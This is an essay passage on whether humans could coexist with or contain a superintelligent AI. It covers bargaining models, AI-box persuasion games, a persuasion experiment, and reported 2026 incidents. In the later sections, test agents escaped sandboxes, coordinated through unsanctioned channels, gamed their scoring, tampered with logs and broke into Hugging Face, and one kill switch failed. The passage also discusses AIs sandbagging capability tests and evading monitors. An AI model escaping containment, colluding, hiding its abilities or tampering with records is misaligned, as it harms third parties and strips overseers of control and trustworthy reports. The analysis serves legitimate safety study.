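Researchers would also need to tell whether a particular AI meets Saklakov's condition. They would have to compare everything it could gain by cooperating with everything it could gain by taking over, and this may be impossible to compute in practice for an AI that plans across the whole world.

Human behaviour would be easier to study. An AI deciding whether to trust people could look at whether companies had kept earlier promises to AIs when breaking them would have been profitable. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, because humans could get away with refusing. People who meant to break their word later would be less likely to sacrifice that advantage.

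But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers who worry that such rights would be hard to withdraw. They expect that if an AI tried to take over and failed, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would not stop them. They are probably correct, and an AI could reach the same conclusion. A peaceful AI would then have to consider that humans might cancel its rights because of something another AI had done.

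## Whether an AI that no longer needs humans has a reason to spare them

Salib and Goldstein's trades would keep the peace only while the AI wanted something from humans. A superintelligence that ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories might want nothing humans could supply. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models mathematically what humans could then expect.

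Most models of bargaining with an AI compare peace with war, but Mohseni compares a peaceful agreement with life before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection prefers paying to a fight, but would be better off if the gang had never arrived. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Byrnes suggested that as humans had less to offer, the AIs' best offer might become a painless death in return for not resisting, which both sides would still prefer to war.

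### Dividing one resource

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productively humans can use resources. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. The model calls this the human baseline, *b_H*. If AI lets humans use resources five times as productively, they can reach the same welfare with a fifth of the resources, so the share they need, *x_h*, is 0.2.

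The AI's capability, κ, is how much it can produce towards its own goal with all the resources and full human help. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that output it could still produce without humans. Its care for humans, α, is the weight it gives to their welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (it wants nothing else). If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of their former welfare, and the AI loses a fraction γ of its full output.

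Suppose the AI has no care for humans. If it makes a deal, it produces κ(1 − *x*). If it breaks off talks, it can use everything but produces only κθ, and conflict reduces this by κγ. It therefore prefers the deal only when *x* is below 1 − θ + γ. Humans can keep their former standard of living only if

*x_h* < 1 − θ + γ.

In this model, 1 − θ is what the AI would lose without human help, and γ is what it would lose in a conflict. Together they measure human leverage. Capability cancels out of the condition, so a more capable AI isn't automatically more dangerous. More capable AIs are more dangerous in the model because Mohseni assumes they will need humans less and be harder for humans to hurt.

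With *x_h* at 0.2, an AI that would lose half its output without humans would be willing to leave them up to half the resources, which is more than they need. At θ = 0.85 it would leave them at most 0.15, which is too little. If humans could also destroy a tenth of its output, the limit would rise to 0.25 and they could again keep their former standard of living. Once the AI is fully independent, humans must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output to keep that standard. An ability to destroy 10 units would threaten half the output of an AI with κ = 20, but only 1% of the output of one with κ = 1,000.

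Meeting the condition allows a deal that is good for both sides, but humans may not get it. Suppose a breakdown would halve their welfare, and the workforce could keep going on even less. An AI with all the bargaining power could then hold humans to about half their former welfare, however much it depended on their work. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions, leaving out any losses the AI would suffer from conflict. A deal that was good for both sides existed in 62% of them, but humans got one in only 37% if the AI didn't care about them. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

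Humans could also survive below the baseline. With *s* = 5, they could have a tenth of their former welfare with about 1.3% of the resources. If that were enough to live on, they would need far less leverage to stay alive than to stay comfortable.

### How much care would be enough

When θ is 1 and γ is 0, humans have no leverage left. If the AI still wants what they have, only its care for them can protect their standard of living. By leaving them the share *x_h*, it gives up κ*x_h* of its own output and gains human welfare of *b_H*. The exchange is worthwhile to it only if α*b_H* is greater than (1 − α)κ*x_h*, so α has to be above

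κ*x_h* / (κ*x_h* + *b_H*).

With *x_h* at 0.2 and *b_H* at 0.632, this lower bound is about 0.76 for an AI with κ = 10, 0.97 at κ = 100, and 0.997 at κ = 1,000. A more capable AI could make more with the resources that humans use, so it has to care about humans more to leave those resources alone.

α has no natural scale, so these figures depend on the unit of measurement. If someone counted the AI's paperclips in boxes of ten, κ would fall from 1,000 to 100 and the care required from 0.997 to 0.97, although the AI would be exactly the same. Mohseni therefore attaches meaning only to α's rise towards 1 as capability grows, not to any particular value.

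That rise depends on insatiable goals, meaning that the AI's use for another unit of resources keeps growing relative to what humans could do with it. When Mohseni re-solved the model using goals whose value did not grow with capability, no case required α to be 0.9 or more, down from about 42% of cases. The rise also stops if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. If both reach 1,000, humans need only a thousandth of the resources and the bound is about 0.61. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy however good their technology is.

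Christiano estimates that humans need perhaps a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. This doesn't lower the bound for an AI that values every unit of resources equally, because with a billion times more resources, *x_h* falls and κ rises by the same factor.

### An AI with no use for human land

A superintelligence that didn't need humans might not bargain with them. If it could get everything it wanted elsewhere, humans would lose nothing when bargaining failed. In the model, δ would be 0 and they would keep their full 0.632, even with no leverage over the AI and no care from it. Mohseni accepts this. The partnership would end because neither side would be supplying the other, but humans would be no worse off than before AI.

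This is the strongest version of the hope behind non-interference, and it doesn't depend on trust or kindness. The AI's independence could even make humans safer, because an AI that relied on human workers would have a reason to control them and would lose that reason once it had its own machines. Barnett makes a related point in a comparison with hunter-gatherers, that people with little power rarely get in anyone's way.

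But an AI can have no use for people and still want what they own. Mohseni argues that δ is above 0 whenever the AI wants land, energy or materials that humans hold, as it would if its goals were insatiable. Even without attacking anyone, it could leave people with less electricity and farmland by outbidding them. The model assumes that an AI that breaks off talks can use the whole resource. Humans can't also keep the whole of it, so they lose nothing only if the AI gets its supplies elsewhere.

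Humans might also value being able to correct an AI, and no amount of land would make up for losing this. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI with limited goals could satisfy people who cared only about consumption while giving up little. But to satisfy people who also want to be able to correct it, the AI has to care about them enough to accept correction. Under non-interference, humans would have given up the power to correct it from the start.

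### Taxing instead of taking

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that a superintelligence might want human property and still not take all of it. Thompson imagines an AI that doesn't value human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. As long as governments can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If it becomes too strong to punish, people may still be able to move their production to a rival AI's territory, so it takes less from them so that they will stay.

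Even with no rivals, the AI is like a dictator who expects to rule for a long time. If it takes everything, people have little reason to produce more. Suppose it can either take a tax of 40 tonnes of zinc every year, or seize 100 tonnes this year and get only 10 a year afterwards. If it values a tonne each year at 90% of a tonne the year before, taxing is worth as much to it as 400 tonnes now, and seizing 190. If it values a tonne each year at only half of a tonne the year before, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110. Let *S* be the first haul, *L* each later haul, *T* the yearly tax, and *d* the AI's patience, meaning the value of a tonne next year as a fraction of a tonne now. Taxing is worth at least as much as seizing when *d*(*S* − *L*) is at least *S* − *T*, which in this example means *d* must be at least two-thirds.

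Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers hope to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more likely to plunder.

Humans may have some protection even from an AI that gets only one chance to take from them. They can produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more unless the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson bases this argument on an earlier model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

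The argument also assumes that the AI gains more from taxing people than from taking over the things they work with. In the example, suppose the AI's robots could run the mines and produce 60 tonnes a year. Seizing the mines would bring in 100 tonnes at once and 60 in every later year, which is always more than the tax of 40. Patience would only strengthen the AI's reason to seize the mines, because a patient AI puts more value on the later years of production. Refusing to work wouldn't protect people either, because the robots could run the mines without them.

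Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to pollute less. But an AI that wanted nothing humans owned would be hard to pay. He also accepts that an AI with a long-term interest in human output could enslave people, giving them food, healthcare and education so that they would produce more.

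### Better at everything

Thompson thinks human labour would remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might mine zinc better than any human and still have more valuable uses for its computing power.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith gives an example. With the same computing power, an AI can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but each appointment it takes means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human.

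Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable things to do with AI, so there would still be better uses for it than the least valuable jobs. But the argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to humans, such as computing power. People need energy too, so if the AI's owners could turn more energy into more computing power, they might profit by outbidding people for fuel and food. Smith thinks chip factories are the more likely bottleneck for now, and that governments could limit data centres if necessary. A promise to leave a superintelligence alone would rule out that option.

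Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that AI would leave any essential work entirely to humans. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every job and computing power keeps growing. Growth would eventually stall if, for example, only a fixed number of humans produced energy, so AI ends up doing every kind of essential work. People can work alongside it or do jobs that growth doesn't depend on. Their wages stay above zero but can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

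Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that computers might one day perform 10^54. Ten billion people would then supply at most one part in 10^26 of the total computing power. If that were also the fraction of output the AI would lose without them, Mohseni's condition would require people to live on an even smaller share of the resources. Average wages could still be higher than before AI if computing power and human skill "are the only scarce resources", as Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo, but land could be scarce too.

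All of this assumes that the AI has to pay for what it wants. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that either country can refuse to trade in David Ricardo's original example, where England and Portugal exchange cloth for wine. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, he would still do best to give each country the work it was relatively good at, but the Portuguese might not benefit. A commenter adds that human help could be worth less than nothing once the AI counted the time spent checking it.

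*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are better placed than horses were because humans can use new technology and will own the AIs. Nobody would own a superintelligence that humans had set free, but people might still be able to use its technology. Comparative advantage could then guarantee them work, but one reader replied that the work might not pay enough to live on.

### Mitochondria and horses

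Very unequal partnerships can last a long time in nature. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, which now controls them. Mohseni points out that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the work it had needed them for.

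The cropland used to feed horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*. Farm horses and mules alone ate the output of roughly 22% of the country's harvested cropland. Once farmers had tractors, they could use that land for other crops. The number of horses and mules fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958.

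The horse population later recovered. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, puts it at about ten million, and much of the interest in horses is now recreational. This gives some support to Christiano's view that a little care from a powerful species can be enough. But people had bred and lived with horses for thousands of years before they stopped needing them, and the horses alive in 1920 did not benefit from the recovery. Owners also decide how many horses there are and how they live, and an AI would have the same control over humans who survived this way as its domesticated animals.

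The comparison with horses and tractors is imperfect because humans, unlike horses, can foresee being replaced, negotiate, and sabotage production of the machines that would replace them. That is a good reason for humans to act while they still have leverage.

### Who keeps the leverage

An AI's dependence on people doesn't help all of them equally. If many groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni works through an example in which 5% of the population controls the chips and other supplies an AI depends on. This group needs no care from the AI until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs α to be 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. How most people fared would then depend partly on how the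 controlling group treated them.

If several AIs bid for human help, their competition could raise the human share to as much as 1 − θ, but this limit falls to zero as the AIs become independent of humans.

Competition could also eliminate the AIs that cared about people. Suppose caring AIs leave 20% of their resources to humans, uncaring ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. The uncaring AIs spread unless penalties take at least 20% of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate half of what those AIs have, the average loss is 25% and the uncaring AIs die out. If monitors catch only 30%, the average loss is 15% and the uncaring AIs take over. When the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection also becomes less likely as the uncaring share grows. If detection falls in proportion to that share, an average loss that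 starts at 25% would drop below 20% once more than a fifth of the population was uncaring, and the caring AIs would lose control. A superintelligence without rivals wouldn't face this pressure unless it made copies or successors that differed from it.

### What would settle it

Researchers could start by measuring how much an AI still depends on people. They could list every human job involved in making its chips, generating its electricity and repairing its machines, and estimate how long it could continue if people stopped doing each one. An AI that would lose power within a month without human workers still needs humans, however well it scores on tests. Mohseni recommends monitoring this dependence as well as capability. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, AI might never become fully independent, and the condition for a peaceful deal could continue to hold.

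The AI's goals matter more but are harder to measure. Researchers would need to know whether it kept finding uses for more resources as its abilities grew, and whether it wanted the land and energy people were using or could do as well with supplies from elsewhere. If its needs were limited and it could meet them elsewhere, humans might be safe even without leverage over it. If it didn't need people, didn't care about them and always wanted more resources, neither a patient tax policy nor comparative advantage would give it a reason to leave them their land.

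Humans might find it hard to establish even how capable an AI is. If they plan to halt any AI they find to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on their tests. Mohseni shows that this can be true whether or not the AI cares about people, so if humans discovered that an AI had hidden its abilities, they couldn't tell from that whether it cared about them.

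## Whether human guards could refuse to let it out

If humans tried to confine an AI that had no reason to spare them, someone would have to keep refusing to let it out. Many people have thought refusing would be easy, because the AI could only talk and a gatekeeper could always say no.

Yudkowsky thought a gatekeeper's resolve would be no protection against an AI that thought faster and better than any human, because the AI could make the gatekeeper want to release it. He argued about this many times with people who said they couldn't imagine any words having that effect on them. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself, and to pay $10 to a gatekeeper who kept him in the box.

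### Two hours of typing

Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI trying to persuade human gatekeepers to release it. The first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, let him out in March 2002. David McFadzean, who would have won $20 by refusing, let him out that July. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky recalls that McFadzean knew about the first game and didn't think it proved anything.

For those two games, the players had agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already followed those for the AI player in both games. Under these rules, the players type messages in a private chat. The gatekeeper must keep talking for two hours, but the AI player can go on for longer if the gatekeeper is willing. That July, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the game with McFadzean took about four hours.

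The AI player may lie, but can't offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper agrees to it knowingly and voluntarily, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI, or into accepting something that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper can be unreasonable, break character or simply refuse to agree.

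Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and can't consult real friends or a committee. The AI player also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both players then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can say that a week has passed. These rules keep the game short enough for an evening, but they deprive the gatekeeper of time and advice that a real one could have.

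In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky didn't want to hear from people who had read a transcript and were sure they would have resisted. When a critic asked what would happen if the AI player lied, he answered that the gatekeeper decides whether a rule has been broken and must be the one to announce a release.

### Games for thousands of dollars

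Some people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first and lost the other two, for an overall record of three wins and two losses.

Yudkowsky won the first two games, in which the gatekeeper gave up a prize of $10 or $20 by releasing him, but only one of the last three, in which the gatekeeper stood to lose thousands of dollars. This may mean that people hold out when they have a good reason to, but five games are very few. If the stakes made no difference and the two losses were equally likely to fall anywhere in the series, both would fall in the last three games 30% of the time. The gatekeepers also differed in attitude. The first two had said they couldn't imagine giving in, while the later ones seemed to Yudkowsky to be merely curious.

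Yudkowsky stopped playing after his second loss. That loss left him miserable for two days, and he wrote that he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose". He has said almost nothing about how he won the other games, except that he used no bribe or special trick.

Justin Corwin also played the AI, in 26 games listed in the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*. He approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. According to LessWrong, Corwin and Yudkowsky both won many of their games but not all. That isn't enough to calculate a success rate, but it suggests that the early results didn't depend on a talent unique to Yudkowsky.

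### Certain of winning

A software engineer who writes as Datawitch describes a more recent game in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch at first thought the result was certain, so the game would be a waste of two hours. Ra, who played the AI, was a housemate of roughly equal ability. If Ra's arguments were good, Datawitch planned to admit it and refuse anyway.

They typed from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake, and Datawitch gave in. A reader asked whether the same approach would work a second time, and Datawitch said it would, and probably faster.

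Some readers still thought they would win as gatekeeper. One offered to play, betting $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. An AI player with a better than 1 in 11 chance of winning should take that bet, but the reader predicted that nobody would. Another reader had won as gatekeeper without ever reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same.

Unreported games could make the AI player look far more successful than it is. Suppose people play 100 games and the AI player wins 10. If every gatekeeper who gives in writes about it, but only one in nine of those who hold out does, the public will see ten accounts of each outcome, and the AI player will seem to win half the time rather than 10% of the time.

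### What the games are worth as evidence

Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", though he did report his losses as well as his wins. His three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of humanity. They were volunteers with an interest in AI, and such people may be easier or harder to persuade than most.

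Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real AI, such as wanting to warn the public about AI or growing tired of the game. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and report only whether this had happened. Datawitch thought that both players would have talked differently if they had expected to publish the conversation.

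A more serious problem is that the gatekeeper knows nobody will die if they let the AI out. Hal Finney, a programmer on the 2002 mailing list, asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they had wanted to keep the AI confined. He suggested that others question the gatekeeper in public before each game, and Yudkowsky liked the idea.

In response to similar doubts, Datawitch replied that the game is also much easier for the gatekeeper than the real job would be. The AI player is only human, has a few hours, and can't leave without the gatekeeper's consent. Someone guarding a superintelligence might have to refuse it every working day for years. The higher stakes could also give the gatekeeper reasons to release the AI as well as to refuse. A real AI might be able to cure diseases if released, and a gatekeeper could come to feel responsible for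 every patient who died in the meantime.

Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so the games don't show how often a real gatekeeper would fail. But they are good evidence against the common argument that if you can't think of anything that would persuade you to release the AI, nothing could. Several people were sure they would never release it for this reason, and then another human talked them into it within a few hours. As Yudkowsky explains, failing to think of a convincing argument doesn't mean that none exists. A developer therefore shouldn't trust gatekeepers just because they feel sure of themselves.

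### AI against champion debaters

Researchers have also tested how persuasive real AI systems are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

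Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters spent an average of eight paid hours researching the proposals, which they had helped to choose. The table shows how much each group shifted agreement on average, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
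| Top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human's persuasiveness separately, no estimate was higher than the AI's average.

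The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

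In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

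Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. This matters for a guard, who might talk to the same AI every day.

### From an opinion to a release

Unlike the people in these experiments, a guard would have a strong reason to refuse. A participant loses nothing by changing their mind about a policy and very little by giving away a £1 bonus. A guard's employer would also have warned the guard about manipulation, whereas the participants didn't know that an AI might be trying to persuade them.

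Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. A participant could switch from opposition to support by moving from 45 to 55 on the scale. Guards would also start out opposed, but presumably much closer to 0. We can't infer from an average shift of 13 points how many people would go from firm refusal to opening the box.

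A company that trained its guards by having colleagues play the AI would be testing them against weaker persuaders than the systems already on sale. The debaters' results suggest that a few hours of studying an AI's methods may not be enough to match its persuasiveness. However, Hackenburg and colleagues trained people to persuade, and resisting persuasion may be easier to learn.

Persuasion fades, so a waiting period could help guards refuse to release an AI. For example, a guard who wants to release it might have to go six months without any contact with it and then decide again. By then, a wish that came mostly from one long conversation might well have weakened, but any sound evidence that the AI was safe would still be there. Without such a rule, the fading wouldn't help, because a guard who regrets a release the following week can't undo it.

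Limiting the AI to short, slow messages would probably help too. But the slowed AI, an ordinary commercial system, was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. A superintelligence might persuade a guard without saying much, by understanding that guard better than any human could.

### More guards and fewer conversations

Prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, and very few succeed. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread about the game, the pseudonymous Byzantine Laser suggests that this is because a prison has several layers of guards. A guard who wanted to help a prisoner escape would still have to get past another guard at the front door, who has less interest in that prisoner and might report them both.

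Several guards are safer than one only if more than one of them has to agree to release the AI. Suppose each of five guards has a 10% chance of giving in during a year, independently of the others. If any one of them can release the AI, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. If release requires a majority, the chance falls to a little under 1%, and if it requires all five, the chance is one in 100,000.

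But the guards may not fail independently. If there is a 2% chance that the AI can find something that would persuade almost anyone, the risk stays at about 2% however many guards there are. If the guards talk to one another, the first to change sides might also help persuade the rest. A company could reduce this problem by choosing guards with different backgrounds and keeping them apart, but it couldn't be sure they shared no weakness.

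Another poster in the same thread points out that therapists talk to prisoners without holding the keys to their cells. Likewise, the people who talk to an AI could be separate from those with the power to release it, who would never talk to it. Somebody has to communicate with the AI for it to be useful, but the AI would have to persuade that person to persuade someone else, who would see only what the first person passed on.

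Yudkowsky's rules exclude most of these arrangements, because he was testing the claim that a single determined person would be enough. He suggested other versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, and with a gatekeeper who could release the AI but had no right to. He didn't have time to play them himself. His wins are therefore weak evidence against a well-designed system of guards.

Prisons offer limited reassurance about confining a superintelligence, because prisoners are no cleverer on average than their guards. Prisoners also escape when the routine changes. One of Datawitch's readers, who works in a hospital system, remembered two alerts about prisoners who had come in for treatment and escaped from their escorts. An AI's owners would also sometimes depart from routine, for example when they repaired its hardware or changed its staff.

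The prison comparison also assumes that guards only have to say no. In the plan Yudkowsky was arguing against, the AI stays in its box until people are convinced that it is safe. The gatekeeper's job is then more like a parole board's, and requires being open to persuasion by good evidence. A board that never releases anyone will never free a dangerous prisoner, but it isn't doing its job. If the AI provides much of the evidence about its own safety, its gatekeepers have to judge a case that it helped to make.

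Developers already make decisions of this kind. Another of Datawitch's readers pointed out that before a company releases a model, employees read some of its output and decide whether it is fit to release. A model can win their approval without asking for its freedom, by producing work that makes approval seem reasonable, and employees who are eager to launch it may not need much persuading.

The AI may not need anyone's permission to get out if people act on its advice without seeing where it leads, as with Vinge's prisoner. Yudkowsky doesn't count this kind of escape as a win for the AI player, but he suggested a version of the game in which a third party reads the conversation and decides whether it happened. A guard who would never agree to release an AI could still lose that version.

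### Testing the guards

A better experiment would use guards trained for the job, choose them regardless of how confident they felt, and give them a real reason to refuse, such as a bonus of several months' pay. They would face current AI systems as well as skilled human persuaders. Some guards would work alone, while others would need their colleagues' agreement or have to wait before making a final decision. The researchers would announce every game in advance and publish every result, and an independent panel would read the conversations to find out why guards gave in.

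The experiment should include some AIs that are safe to release. Otherwise a guard could get a perfect score by always refusing, and the researchers would not learn whether guards can tell a safe AI from a dangerous one. The researchers could give the guards evidence about each AI, some of it misleading, and count how many dangerous AIs the guards release and how many safe ones they keep confined.

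The experiment would have to be large. If guards refused correctly in all of 300 independent games, the researchers could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate was below about 1% per game. To show with the same confidence that it was below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 games without a failure. A guard who talked to an AI every day would have the equivalent of hundreds of games a year, though conversations with the same AI would not be independent.

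Ethics would also limit what the researchers could do. Yudkowsky gave up the game partly because of what it did to him, and Datawitch found it exhausting. A university would be unlikely to let an AI use everything it could find out about a volunteer's private life, but a hostile superintelligence would have no such limit. The AIs in the experiment would be both less capable than a superintelligence and restrained by the researchers. If trained guards often gave in even to these AIs, developers would have strong evidence that guards could not hold a superintelligence, though guards who never gave in might still fail against one.

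## Whether the technical barriers would hold

Even a guard who never gives in can't contain an AI that can get out without the guard's help. Confinement designs also rely on hardware and software to block every channel the builders don't want the AI to use, so the builders have to know what those channels are.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which the researchers had overlooked a way for signals to reach a circuit. A program that imitated natural selection was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. It tried many arrangements of components on a real circuit board and kept the ones whose output was closest to the intended signal. One successful circuit worked as a radio, using the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying a signal from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating its own.

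Bostrom retells the story in *Superintelligence* and concludes that an open-ended search can use the materials it has in ways that human designers would not think of, and might struggle to explain even afterwards. The program had no concept of a radio, so finding an unlisted channel doesn't take intelligence. But this circuit only received signals, and people can shield the board once they know about such a channel, so the worry is about channels nobody has found yet.

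### Out of the test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran in isolated environments called sandboxes, as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than in its public products to see what the models could do. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained some private data and administrator-level access there, and later took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

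OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Its agents first reached the internet on 26 May, during training, and one of the company's teams noticed some of this activity within days. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not realise how significant it was. They closed some gaps and restarted the tests, and agents were online again by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible, 55 days after their first unintended internet access.

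Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had been trying to do, and found that the agents had been trying to pass the test (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel to work together. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any of the test's tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Cotra compared them to students who steal the answers to an exam, then look for security footage of the theft and try to swap it out.

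The test probably made this worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Many already had the right answer but believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had found it. They carried on attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. Some recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway.

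Nobody had threatened these agents, and the investigators did not find that they were trying to avoid being switched off. They attacked Hugging Face because they thought it had something that would help them pass. A promise not to interfere with them would not have protected Hugging Face. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, an AI harming people it has no quarrel with because they have something it can use.

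The three researchers had six days to investigate, far too little time to read the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had left, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. One of the AI agents they used had taken part in the hack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the researchers don't think it deceived them but can't confirm this.

Cotra also told Axios that only securing test environments is a "losing battle". Developers can close the gaps that today's agents find, but much more capable agents will arrive within six months. If those agents have the same motives, they will look just as hard for any remaining gaps. Cotra wants developers to change the agents' motives as well, and to agree on minimum standards that somebody enforces.

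### Eleven days in September

OpenAI tightened its controls in August and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. On 20 September another research model, which was supposed to be looking up information, got limited access to the internet and reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the internet access to a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

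This escape was much less serious than the one in July, and OpenAI noticed it much faster. The Chinese news site 千龙网 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to resume that training run. But the model had escaped despite a summer of work on the barriers and training that already penalised escapes of this kind. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

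Before the pause, OpenAI relied partly on filtering what its models could reach. It now trains its most capable models without any live internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, and a model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, training stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, after which a central system stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

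OpenAI also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Discovering such gaps in a test is much better than discovering them after a break-in, but the strengthened barriers still had gaps that current AI systems could find.

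Speed of response matters most if the AI needs time to do harm. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so the 18 minutes before a human reviewer saw the September alarm would give it about 34 years of thinking, and 35 seconds would give it more than a year. Networks and machines outside the box would run no faster than usual, so the prisoner could not do 34 years of work there in 18 minutes. But it could have finished planning and prepared for the halt before it tripped any alarm.

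### Too weak to do much harm

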